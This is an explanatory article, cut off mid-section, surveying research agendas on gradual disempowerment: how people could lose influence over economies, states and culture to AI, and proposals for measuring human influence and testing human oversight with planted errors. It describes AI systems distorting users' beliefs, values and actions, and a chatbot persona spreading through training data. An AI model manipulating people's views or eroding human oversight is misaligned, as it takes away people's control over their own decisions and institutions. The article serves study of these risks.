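# Research agendas proposed in response to gradual disempowerment

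## What problem are these research agendas meant to solve?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence takes over the work and judgement that these systems now get from humans. This could happen without any AI seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. A version of the paper appeared that July at ICML, a machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In response, researchers have proposed several programmes of work to measure how much influence people still have, limit what AI may do inside institutions, build tools for collective decisions, give each person an AI representative, and work out how a whole society could stay responsive to its members.

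Most work on catastrophic AI risk has dealt with deliberate misuse, or with an AI system that has the wrong goals and suddenly takes control. The usual technical remedy is one-operator alignment, which means making an AI system do what its user or developer wants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a society full of obedient AI systems, each doing what some firm or ministry asked, could still drift away from what people want. They therefore use "alignment" broadly, to mean how well any system, whether a chatbot or an economy, satisfies what people want individually or together. They do not claim that today's economies and states are just. Other writers had described slow losses of control earlier. Critics object that such accounts do not adequately explain the social mechanisms they propose, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this objection at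 length.

### Six steps and a cup of coffee

The argument consists of six claims. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how the economy works today, and the example also illustrates most of the other claims.

1. Large societal systems, such as markets and governments, mostly deliver what people want, but nothing in their nature makes them do so. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee. The farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas who make that possible are mostly looking after themselves.
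2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose and partly without meaning to. A coffee drinker can boycott a brand. But the larger reason shops cater to coffee drinkers is that coffee drinkers have money, and they have it mainly because somebody needs their work.
3. If the systems stop relying on human labour and thought, people's hold on them weakens in both respects. Once machines grow, ship and serve the coffee, and do the drinkers' own jobs too, wages no longer reach the drinkers. A boycott by people with little to spend costs a company little, and a strike by people it does not employ costs it nothing.
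4. Where a system already rewards harm, AI will chase the reward more effectively. Coffee is not much help here. David Duvenaud, a co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave a better example to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit with a podcast. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait videos, and the makers know what they are making, but makers of anything longer and better lose their audience. An obedient AI for every maker would leave that incentive where it is.
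5. Societal systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the next. A coffee company with no staff can still lobby a government and buy advertising.
6. If the economy, the state and culture all drift, and drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens. At the extreme they cannot secure food. Kulveit and colleagues class the permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe.

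The argument depends largely on the claim about AI replacing human labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, the total value of what the economy produces, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. So the loop from wages to spending and back makes up most of the economy. Earlier machines took over narrow jobs like weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete at nearly all cognitive work, including whatever people would move on to.

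Duvenaud doubts that comparative advantage, the standard economic argument that people will still have work, will hold in practice. He accepts that someone who is worse at everything can still trade profitably with someone better, but argues that a worker can be more trouble than the work is worth. Even if the law allowed it, he points out, employers wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour. Competition adds to the problem, since firms that insist on human oversight lose to firms that don't. And as people come to expect machines to take over a skill, they stop learning it, which brings the replacement forward. Falling wages may not provide an early warning, because in one path that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise while automation proceeds and then collapse before it is complete.

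### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Explicit control covers the deliberate actions people take to steer a system, such as voting, striking, boycotting, or choosing one employer over another. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment does more than explicit control to keep systems serving people, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

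Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs police officers, who can refuse orders. As Duvenaud put it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." AI could supply both the revenue and the policing. A government that relied on it might still hold elections, but would lose much less by taking liberties away than it would now.

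Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as beliefs, customs and art that spread from person to person and compete to be adopted. People use schools, criticism and content moderation to steer which ones spread. Belief systems that ruin their believers also tend to disappear with them, which limits how harmful such systems can get. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex, and that no longer exists. If AI systems come to write, recommend and discuss most of what circulates, an idea could spread widely without benefiting any human.

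Kulveit and colleagues offer "Sydney", a volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an early example of culture reproducing without people. Users posted their exchanges with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the example is doubtful because people posted the exchanges themselves and did so because they found Sydney entertaining.

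A remedy such as a better voting system strengthens explicit control. If implicit alignment disappears, explicit control has to become strong enough to make up for the loss, unless somebody finds a new reason for institutions to need people.

### Losing a share, losing a livelihood

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that would feel very different. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP heads towards zero, and people live on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income. Crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law is. The paper compares the cultural effects to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have enriched their art and networks, but they remain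 marginal within the states around them.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers could also stop making goods that take a lot of resources for people, whose share of total spending would be shrinking. Some things, especially entertainment, might still be cheap because AI thinking would cost so little.

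Duvenaud expects the comfortable phase to come first and perhaps to last a long time. The danger begins when the machine economy has doubled often enough that some basic resource runs short. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, asked why people who own the AI systems would not simply collect the profits. Duvenaud compared them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. He conceded that he has no decisive explanation for why human owners would fail to keep even a small income indefinitely. This is the weakest part of the argument. Replacing people with AI leads fairly directly to a smaller human share of the economy, but people would become destitute only if property rights failed or the price of land and energy rose faster than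 their income.

### Why one system cannot simply rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that society's checks and balances will prevent gradual disempowerment, and any response to the problem has to address them all. These checks include the state's ability to regulate an economy that stops serving people, and public opinion's ability to correct a state that goes wrong. The first reason for doubt is that incentives to hand work over to AI act on each system separately. Companies want the profits, states want an edge over other states, and individuals find AI useful or good company, so a system that is supposed to correct another is likely to be drifting away from serving people too.

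Misalignment also spreads between systems, through the same channels that let one system correct another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise spend those profits to shift laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement, which brings in more profit. Kulveit and colleagues do not say where this process starts, but *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts in culture, where people form the values with which they govern. On this account, a distorted culture leads to distorted politics, then to bad economic regulation, then to faster adoption of AI and further distortion. As support, the paper asserts that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election outcomes, citing one work from 2014. This is weak evidence for such a large causal claim, and the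 order in which these systems become distorted remains an open question.

Fixing the economic problem can make the political one worse. Suppose AI does most of the work in some country and most citizens have lost their wages. The government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income, so people can buy things again. The government used to get its money largely from what citizens earned, so it lost revenue whenever they were badly educated, on strike or unwilling to cooperate. Now its money comes from AI companies, and citizens are mainly an expense. They depend on the government for an income it can threaten to cut, and it has less reason to treat them well because they can no longer threaten its revenue.

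Duvenaud thinks politics would also turn nastier. If a state payment is everyone's only income, people get ahead by campaigning for a larger payment to their own group. A government that faces millions of full-time campaigners then has a motive to restrict protest.

The nearest real cases are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on this comparison, but the evidence they cite is mixed. Oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians live well. They also quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-ruling autocrats and similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to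 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

Rulers whose revenue does not depend on citizens can therefore neglect them, but will not necessarily do so. Eibl and Hertog argue that how rulers use the money depends on the threats they see to their hold on power. If they are right, the comparison with oil may understate the risk from AI, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to also remove much of that threat.

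*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) restates the worry about rentier states and concludes that governments must pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to. (It also counts Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those mortality figures.) Acting early makes the tax easier to pass, but the state would still then depend on AI revenue, which is the condition in the worked example.

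Other remedies have the same problem. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content also decides what they may say and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more exposed to cultural changes.

### Four families of response and no plan

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses into four families. One is measuring how much influence people still have, for instance by recording AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, or the proportion of widely consumed culture that people make. Measurement does not restore influence, but nobody can tell without it whether the other responses are working.

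Proposed limits on AI include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Every limit gives up some benefit, and the larger the benefit, the stronger the motive to evade the limit. If one country adopts limits alone, the most powerful economies may also end up belonging to states whose people have the least say.

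Proposals to strengthen human influence include faster and more representative democratic procedures, forecasting tools, and AI representatives that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. Giving individuals more power does not necessarily help. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, because citizens are themselves exposed to cultural influence.

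The fourth family is system-wide alignment, research into how a society of people, institutions and AI systems could, as a whole, stay responsive to human interests. The other three depend on it for some account of what should be preserved. It is also the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues name fields that might contribute, including systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science, but do not yet have a method.

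They acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment," but they still think people can intervene. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from 80,000 Hours for people choosing what to work on, calls the likelihood of the various scenarios very uncertain and the best interventions unclear. It mainly recommends more research.

### The agendas since January 2025

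The proposals came quickly, and several of the same people were behind them.

- January 2025: Kulveit and colleagues published the argument and the four families of response.
- April 2025: Drago and Laine called for defences against AI catastrophes that do not centralise power, for AI that assists people and answers to individual users, and for institutions that stay closer to citizens.
- May 2025: Douglas (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, listed work he wanted others to take up, including descriptions of a good outcome, indicators, historical parallels, simulated societies, coordination tools and a theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other.
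- 31 May 2025: the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, offered an alternative list, written in about an hour and a half, that favoured making AI companies let outsiders customise their models, aligning AI representatives to individuals, and raising public awareness.
- August 2025: Duvenaud recorded his interview, which came out in January 2026 as 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), and described projects under way, among them a Gradual Disempowerment Index, language models trained only on old texts to test forecasting methods, and Workshop Labs, a start-up he advises that plans to give people AI assistants trained on their own data.
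- January 2026: Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a group that includes Douglas and Duvenaud, published the first large empirical study, of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude.

Nearly all of this work consists of proposals. Sharma and colleagues collected data, but they studied whether conversations risk distorting an individual's beliefs, value judgements or actions, which is only distantly related to whether citizens can still influence a government. The idea of gradual disempowerment has spread faster than the research, and by October 2026 it had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

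In his title, Greenblatt treats the "intelligence curse" and gradual disempowerment as roughly the same thing. The curse is narrower, since everything in it follows from the incentives of powerful actors. Drago and Laine define it as the loss of those actors' incentive to invest in people once they have general-purpose AI. On their account, states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. Replying to Greenblatt, Laine wrote that he expected Kulveit and his co-authors to see gradual disempowerment as the broader idea, since it also includes subtle kinds of cultural misalignment. Douglas has a related complaint about readers who reduce his paper to a warning about competition. He notes that technology can make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as certain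 drugs already do.

If Drago and Laine's programme succeeded and people remained economically valuable for decades, governments would still need them and the intelligence curse would not take hold. But these well-paid people could still get their opinions, and much of their company, from AI systems whose effect on culture nobody was guiding, and that influence would affect how they voted.

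## Can human influence over economies and governments be measured?

Human influence is the ability to change what an economy or a government does. Wages are an incomplete measure of it, because well-paid voters could still get most of their opinions from AI systems. Observing influence directly would require knowing what a group of people wanted, what happened, and what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Duvenaud raised this difficulty in his 80,000 Hours interview and counts solving it among the most basic work still to be done. Humanity as a whole is harder to assess than a company or a ministry because, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, it has no seat of authority and no explicit objectives. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, and Kulveit and colleagues list many of them.

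### Wages and the AI industry

The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. It is a rough measure of how much an economy still depends on human work, and the data are good. In US businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP, it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary release *Productivity and Costs* (2026). On a broader Commerce Department measure, workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

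Most of the fall in workers' share of income came too early to show that gradual disempowerment is already under way. The share stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), and has mostly been between about 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to weaker bargaining power, automation of all kinds, or changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effects on the labour market so far appear small and somewhat mixed.

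Changes of a few tenths of a point in the labour share deserve little weight. Reuters gave 52.8% for the second quarter, which is lower than the third-quarter "record", probably because BLS has since revised its data. In November, BLS raised its estimate of annualised hourly pay growth for the second quarter from 2.6% to 4.0%. Pay can also rise while the labour share falls. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1%.

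*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) proposes tracking this kind of gap as "Ghost GDP", the amount by which growth in real output exceeds growth in the income that supports consumption. The BLS figures allow a crude estimate. Output grew 2.3% over the year and total real pay grew about 1.2% (hours rose 0.2% and hourly pay 1.0%), so the gap was about one percentage point. If the government closed the gap with transfers, household spending would recover, but workers would not regain any bargaining power.

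AI's own share of GDP is much harder to establish. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, treat the AI sector as one industry and estimate its US output at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of GDP. They had to construct the figure themselves because the national accounts have no AI category and instead include AI under broader headings like software, semiconductors and IT services. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds that it is often impossible to say which services contain AI. Statisticians usually address this kind of problem with a satellite account, a supplement that regroups official data around one theme. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) cite US examples in which the marine economy made up 1.8% of GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0%. Britain's Office for National Statistics has set out its approach to an AI version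 in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

Even a perfect account of AI output would measure only the AI industry's sales. If a law firm uses AI to draft its contracts, the AI company's subscription fee counts as AI output and the rest of the firm's bill counts as legal services. Free tools generate no sales, and Brookings notes that the time they save does not show up as higher output or income. Sales can also understate growth in output when prices fall. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew by roughly 2,600% a year, because each dollar bought so much more of it. AI could therefore come to do most of a country's cognitive work while accounting for a small share of its spending.

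### Who makes the decision

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, and how much money they spend without supervision. These measures track human influence more closely than wages do, because everyone could stay employed while AI systems made all the important decisions.

Measures of AI decision-making and of unsupervised AI spending both need clearer definitions. If an AI system picks a takeover target, writes the case for it and drafts the offer, and a board then approves the deal in ten minutes, it is unclear who made the decision. Software already bids for online advertising space without anybody approving each bid, but few people would call that a loss of control, because a person sets the budget and can stop the campaign. A useful count of unsupervised spending would have to separate spending within limits that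 people chose from spending where the AI system also chose the purpose. Globally comparable data on tasks delegated to AI and on human overrides also do not yet exist, according to *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026).

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a policy research organisation, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to make "who decides" precise. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing among themselves, and minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AI systems the minimal ones contain.

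Counting decisive coalitions can show a loss of human influence that counting human members would understate. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems hold two seats, one of the ten coalitions is entirely human and none consists only of AI systems. If AI systems take a third seat, no all-human coalition remains and one all-AI coalition appears. Although the number of human members falls only from three to two, people go from being able to decide alone to needing an AI system's consent for any decision.

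AI systems can have this effect without holding any seats. Moon and Boudreaux call one route "agenda control", where an AI system shapes which options reach the people who vote. If it cuts two hundred candidates for a contract to three, all five votes may still be human, but the committee will never discuss the other 197. An audit therefore has to cover the shortlist as well as the vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they get to decide, and how many kinds of task one system handles. He and his colleagues were then developing "agency audits" that could accompany the release of new models.

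### Laws, courts and votes

Kulveit and colleagues list the complexity of legislation as their first political indicator, reasoning that citizens and legislators cannot steer laws they cannot understand. Governments publish their laws, so anyone can count words, exceptions and cross-references. However, tax codes were complicated well before AI, and a chatbot that explains a complicated law can make it easier for an ordinary person to use. A rise in complexity would matter most if legislators could no longer explain their own bills without AI.

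Measuring AI's role in lawmaking and the courts requires a different approach, counting how many bills AI systems draft, how many rulings rely on their analysis, and how much police or security work they direct. These counts depend on officials disclosing their use of AI. They also need to be weighted by importance, because a judge who asks AI for the verdict gives up far more of the job than one who has it check citations.

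The political indicator closest to influence itself is whether votes still change outcomes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical government in about 2049 that keeps its democratic form while the systems generating its policy recommendations hold the power. Turnout and the number of parties could miss this shift because both could still look normal. A researcher could instead compare places where one party narrowly won with places where it narrowly lost, and see whether their laws and budgets then diverged. If the divergence shrank over the decades, votes would have come to matter less. AI would be only one possible reason, since courts, creditors and treaties also limit what a winning party can do.

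For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content AI systems produce, how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems become, and how ideas spread as AI becomes more involved. However, who produced a work is a poor guide to who influenced it, because a novelist may have AI write most of the text and still get the book she wanted, while a human video-maker may follow whatever a recommendation algorithm rewards.

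### Adoption is not disempowerment

Many of these indicators measure how much AI does, which does not show how much influence people have. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost anything important, and many would consider the change an improvement. AI adoption is also hard to measure. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026) warns that workers may not know that their software includes AI, and that two survey respondents who both report using AI may use it for very different shares of their work.

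The same number can describe two very different societies, so better counting would not solve the problem. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 100 and wages of 40, giving both a labour share of 40%. In the first, the other 60 goes to pension funds in which nearly every adult has a stake. Members elect the trustees who vote the funds' shares, and can replace those trustees if a company behaves badly. In the second, the other 60 goes to a few investment funds, and an AI system casts their shareholder votes without anyone reviewing them. Citizens of the second country have lost most of the influence over companies that citizens of the first still have through ownership.

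A statistician could tell the two apart by recording who owns the shares, who casts the votes and how often an owner overrules the system. If the first country's labour share had been 60% a decade earlier, its citizens would have swapped influence through work for influence through ownership, and the fall in the labour share would exaggerate their loss of influence. Duvenaud could not settle whether property rights would protect people's influence as reliably as being needed for their work does.

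### Formal definitions of power

One approach is to define power mathematically and compute it. The available definitions come from research on artificial agents, and a small example shows where they differ. In this example, a passenger in a lobby gets into a lift with four buttons, rides to one of four floors and stays there.

Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the greatest amount of information that a person's action could carry about what happens next:

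$$\text{Empowerment}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $A$ the action and $S'$ the resulting state. The mutual information $I(A;S')$ is the number of bits that the action provides about the resulting state. The formula takes the maximum over all probability distributions $p(a)$ of actions, so it measures the influence someone could have, regardless of how they usually act. Four working buttons lead to four distinguishable results, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If all four buttons led to the first floor, empowerment would be zero.

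Turner and colleagues' POWER, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, brings in goals. It is the average success that someone could achieve across many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

A goal $R$ gives every state a score, and $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of goals. $V^*_R$ is the highest total score reachable from $s$ when each later step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the person gets that score whatever they do, and the fraction in front rescales the total to a per-step average. If each floor is worth an independent random amount between 0 and 1 to the passenger, POWER is the expected value of the best reachable floor, which is 0.8 with four reachable floors and 0.5 with one.

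Both measures assume the best possible use of the options, which real people may not manage. The post on measuring disempowerment pictures an AI system that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise objects that the information measure has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Heitzig and Potham's "individual power" starts from what people would actually achieve, and Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write it as

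$$P(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $C(s,g)$ is the probability, discounted for delay if one wishes, that the person would attain goal $g$ if they pursued it. The exponent $\zeta$ is at least 1, and higher values give more credit for attaining a few goals reliably than for a moderate chance at many. If the passenger's possible goals are simply to reach each of the four floors, the measures come out as follows.

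| Lift | Empowerment | POWER | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four buttons work | 2 bits | 0.8 | 2 |
| Every button leads to a wrong floor, and the passenger trusts the labels | 2 bits | 0.8 | −∞ (no goal attained) |
| Every button leads to the first floor | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 |

The rewiring does not change empowerment or POWER. Empowerment can also reward irrelevant control. If a passenger is in a lift stuck in the lobby but can switch ten lamps on and off, the 1,024 possible lamp patterns provide 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as a working lift. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove general versions of both failures. They also show that a high probability of attaining one's goals guarantees a minimum of empowerment, but that one can have high empowerment without any guaranteed chance of attaining them. In their simulations of random environments, the measures agreed on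 the best state about half the time.

A company could estimate a quantity related to empowerment from its interaction logs by comparing how often people who pursue a goal attain it with how often chance alone would satisfy it. This method might suit a benefits website, where applicants mostly want the same few things. For someone writing text, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) estimates a version of empowerment using a language model as a stand-in for the writer.

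Empowerment is much harder to measure for a country. One voter among millions has almost none on this definition, even in a healthy democracy, so adding up individual scores would reveal little. If the electorate is treated as a single agent, its score depends on which outcomes are counted. When two parties take the same AI system's advice on every law, a two-party election still gives voters one bit of influence over who holds office but none over the laws. The analyst must therefore make a political judgement beforehand about which outcomes matter. Gains for one person can also be losses for another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant helping its user can reduce a bystander's ability to affect what happens.

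### Predictions, self-reports and planted errors

The other remedies test people directly. One checks whether they can predict what a system will do. An agency could show its staff a hundred past applications, ask which ones the AI system approved, and compare their answers with the record. Staff who cannot predict its decisions are poorly placed to steer it. The measuring post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. But people can predict a system without controlling it, just as a prisoner can know the guards' timetable perfectly without being able to change it.

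Asking people whether they feel in control is cheaper, and interviews can explain why usage figures in a profession are rising. But self-reports can miss a loss of influence that people find pleasant. Boudreaux told RAND that such a loss could feel like a convenience or a relief, and people cannot report missing an option they never knew about. Sharma and colleagues examine conversations with Claude instead of relying on self-report.

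The most concrete proposal is to plant errors in the work that human reviewers check. Suppose an AI system sends reviewers 1,000 recommendations, and testers have planted errors in 50 of them. The reviewers reject 10 recommendations, including 5 with planted errors. Their approval rate is 99% (990 of 1,000), and their catch rate is 10% (5 of 50).

The testers could not have learned this from the approval rate alone. If the system had made only ten mistakes and the reviewers had caught all ten, they would also have approved 99%. Boudreaux's override rate is similarly ambiguous, because overrides fall both when reviewers stop paying attention and when the AI system gets better. With planted errors, the testers know how many rejections there should have been.

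The reviewers can tell some bad recommendations from good ones, since they rejected 10% of the planted errors (5 of 50) but only about 0.5% of the other recommendations (5 of 950). They still missed the other 45 planted errors. With a sample of only 50, the result is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The testers also have to make the planted errors resemble real mistakes and withdraw them before anyone acts on them.

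A reply to the measuring post accepts the test but says that it will mostly find failures that are easy to anticipate, and that it ignores the incentives of the reviewer's institution. An official may spot an error and keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it and wait months for a response. In the example, reports of all five caught errors could sit in a queue while the payments go out. A fuller test would also measure how long it took somebody to correct each planted error.

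### What exists so far

*Tracking AI Influence* is a public website that presents itself as a response to gradual disempowerment. It gathers indicators of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems, alongside related news. It is open to the adoption objection because its stated subject is AI's growing influence, and AI systems can gain a role without people losing theirs.

The Gradual Disempowerment Index is more ambitious and less developed. When Duvenaud spoke in August 2025, his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was trying to build it with others. They do not appear to have released it by early December 2026. Metaculus already has a Democracy Threat Index. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* welcomes it as an alternative to older democracy indices, which it says rely too much on expert opinion to convince a sceptic. However, democracy can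 be threatened without AI, and the government imagined for 2049 might pass many tests of democratic health.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes an Economic Index that sorts samples of Claude use by work task and by whether people delegate the task or collaborate on it. *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, an online catalogue of research gaps, lists the index as a resource. The split between delegating and collaborating is more informative than a count of users, but it does not directly measure human influence. A shop owner who delegates her bookkeeping may gain time to run the shop, while an official who discusses every decision with Claude may end up adopting its view each time.

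Gondauri and Batiashvili assemble the broadest set of figures. They take public data on AI investment ($252.3 billion by companies in 2024), business adoption, industrial robots, data-centre electricity and projected job changes, and match each to part of what they call "action capacity". For example, investment and adoption represent what software agents can do, and the stock of robots represents what machines can do physically. They don't combine the figures into one index because that could hide differences between the parts. They also state that they do not directly measure full delegation to AI agents, and they leave human override capacity to future work. The figures therefore describe the conditions in which people might hand over decisions and provide no evidence of how many they have handed over.

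Capability benchmarks measure influence even less directly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and records how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Over roughly the same year, hours worked in US nonfarm businesses rose by 0.2%. The index is useful as a warning of which jobs employers could hand over to AI, but it doesn't measure whether they have done so, who would control the proceeds, or political changes such as a government cancelling elections.

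### Thresholds and targets

No one knows what level of any of these measures would be dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the tipping points are, after which people could not recover their influence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. Neither has an agreed scale, as they concede, so nobody can say how wide a gap is too wide.

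Moon and Boudreaux can at least define an end point, a state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to assess whether people could take back control if necessary, which depends on keeping the expertise. That may be the more practical check. For example, a hospital could switch off its scheduling system for a day to see whether the staff can still run the wards. If they managed this year but failed two years later, that would suggest they had lost some of that ability, even if the tipping point is unknown.

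Because misalignment spreads between systems, Kulveit and colleagues also want indicators that cover more than one system. In a country that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, household income and the government's budget would each look fine separately. Comparing them would reveal the problem, since citizens would receive a growing share of their income from the state while the state collected a shrinking share of its revenue from citizens' earnings. Similar comparisons could track AI companies' lobbying spending against legislation, or changes in what people watch against how they vote, although a correlation would not be enough to show that one caused the other.

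An indicator can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This is Goodhart's law, and Douglas lists avoiding it among the open problems. A government that promised to raise the labour share could pay people to do pointless work, which would raise the figure without giving anyone more influence. Reviewers whose bonus depended on catching planted errors could reject 200 of the 1,000 recommendations at random. On average they would catch 10 of the 50 planted errors, twice as many as before, but they would also block 190 other recommendations.

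Douglas suggests using a portfolio of indicators, including some account of what matters but is hard to measure. Several measures are harder to game at once than a single one, and auditors can keep some of their tests secret. But a state that draws its revenue from AI companies would have little reason to fund statistics showing that its citizens were losing influence over it, so the offices that collect them would need funding and legal protection before the state came to depend on that revenue.

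## What does evidence from everyday AI use show about disempowerment?

Few indicators of influence over whole institutions exist yet, but researchers can already study what happens when one person asks an AI system for help. Sharma and colleagues examined consumers' conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

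### Three ways to go wrong about a forest

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI system might give her a false belief about reality by telling her that the area is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but the system presses her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Her value judgement would then be inauthentic. Or she might be short of time and ask the system to draft a public comment, which turns out not to reflect her position. Her beliefs and values would be intact, but her action would be misaligned with them. Under this definition, a system that pressed a supporter of the development into opposing it would disempower her just as much.

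People's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning conditions in which distortion could occur. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls prescriptions and much of what patients understand about their health. This creates potential for disempowerment, but whether any occurs depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. The figures below therefore include cases where disempowerment may not have occurred. For example, someone who has Claude write every message to a new partner counts towards action distortion potential even if they are delighted with the results.

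### Sorting the conversations

AI models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened 1,499,397 conversations and kept 110,233, leaving out purely technical ones and those in which the user wanted to do harm. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of disempowerment potential. Further steps grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. The rates of "severe" ratings in the last column come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

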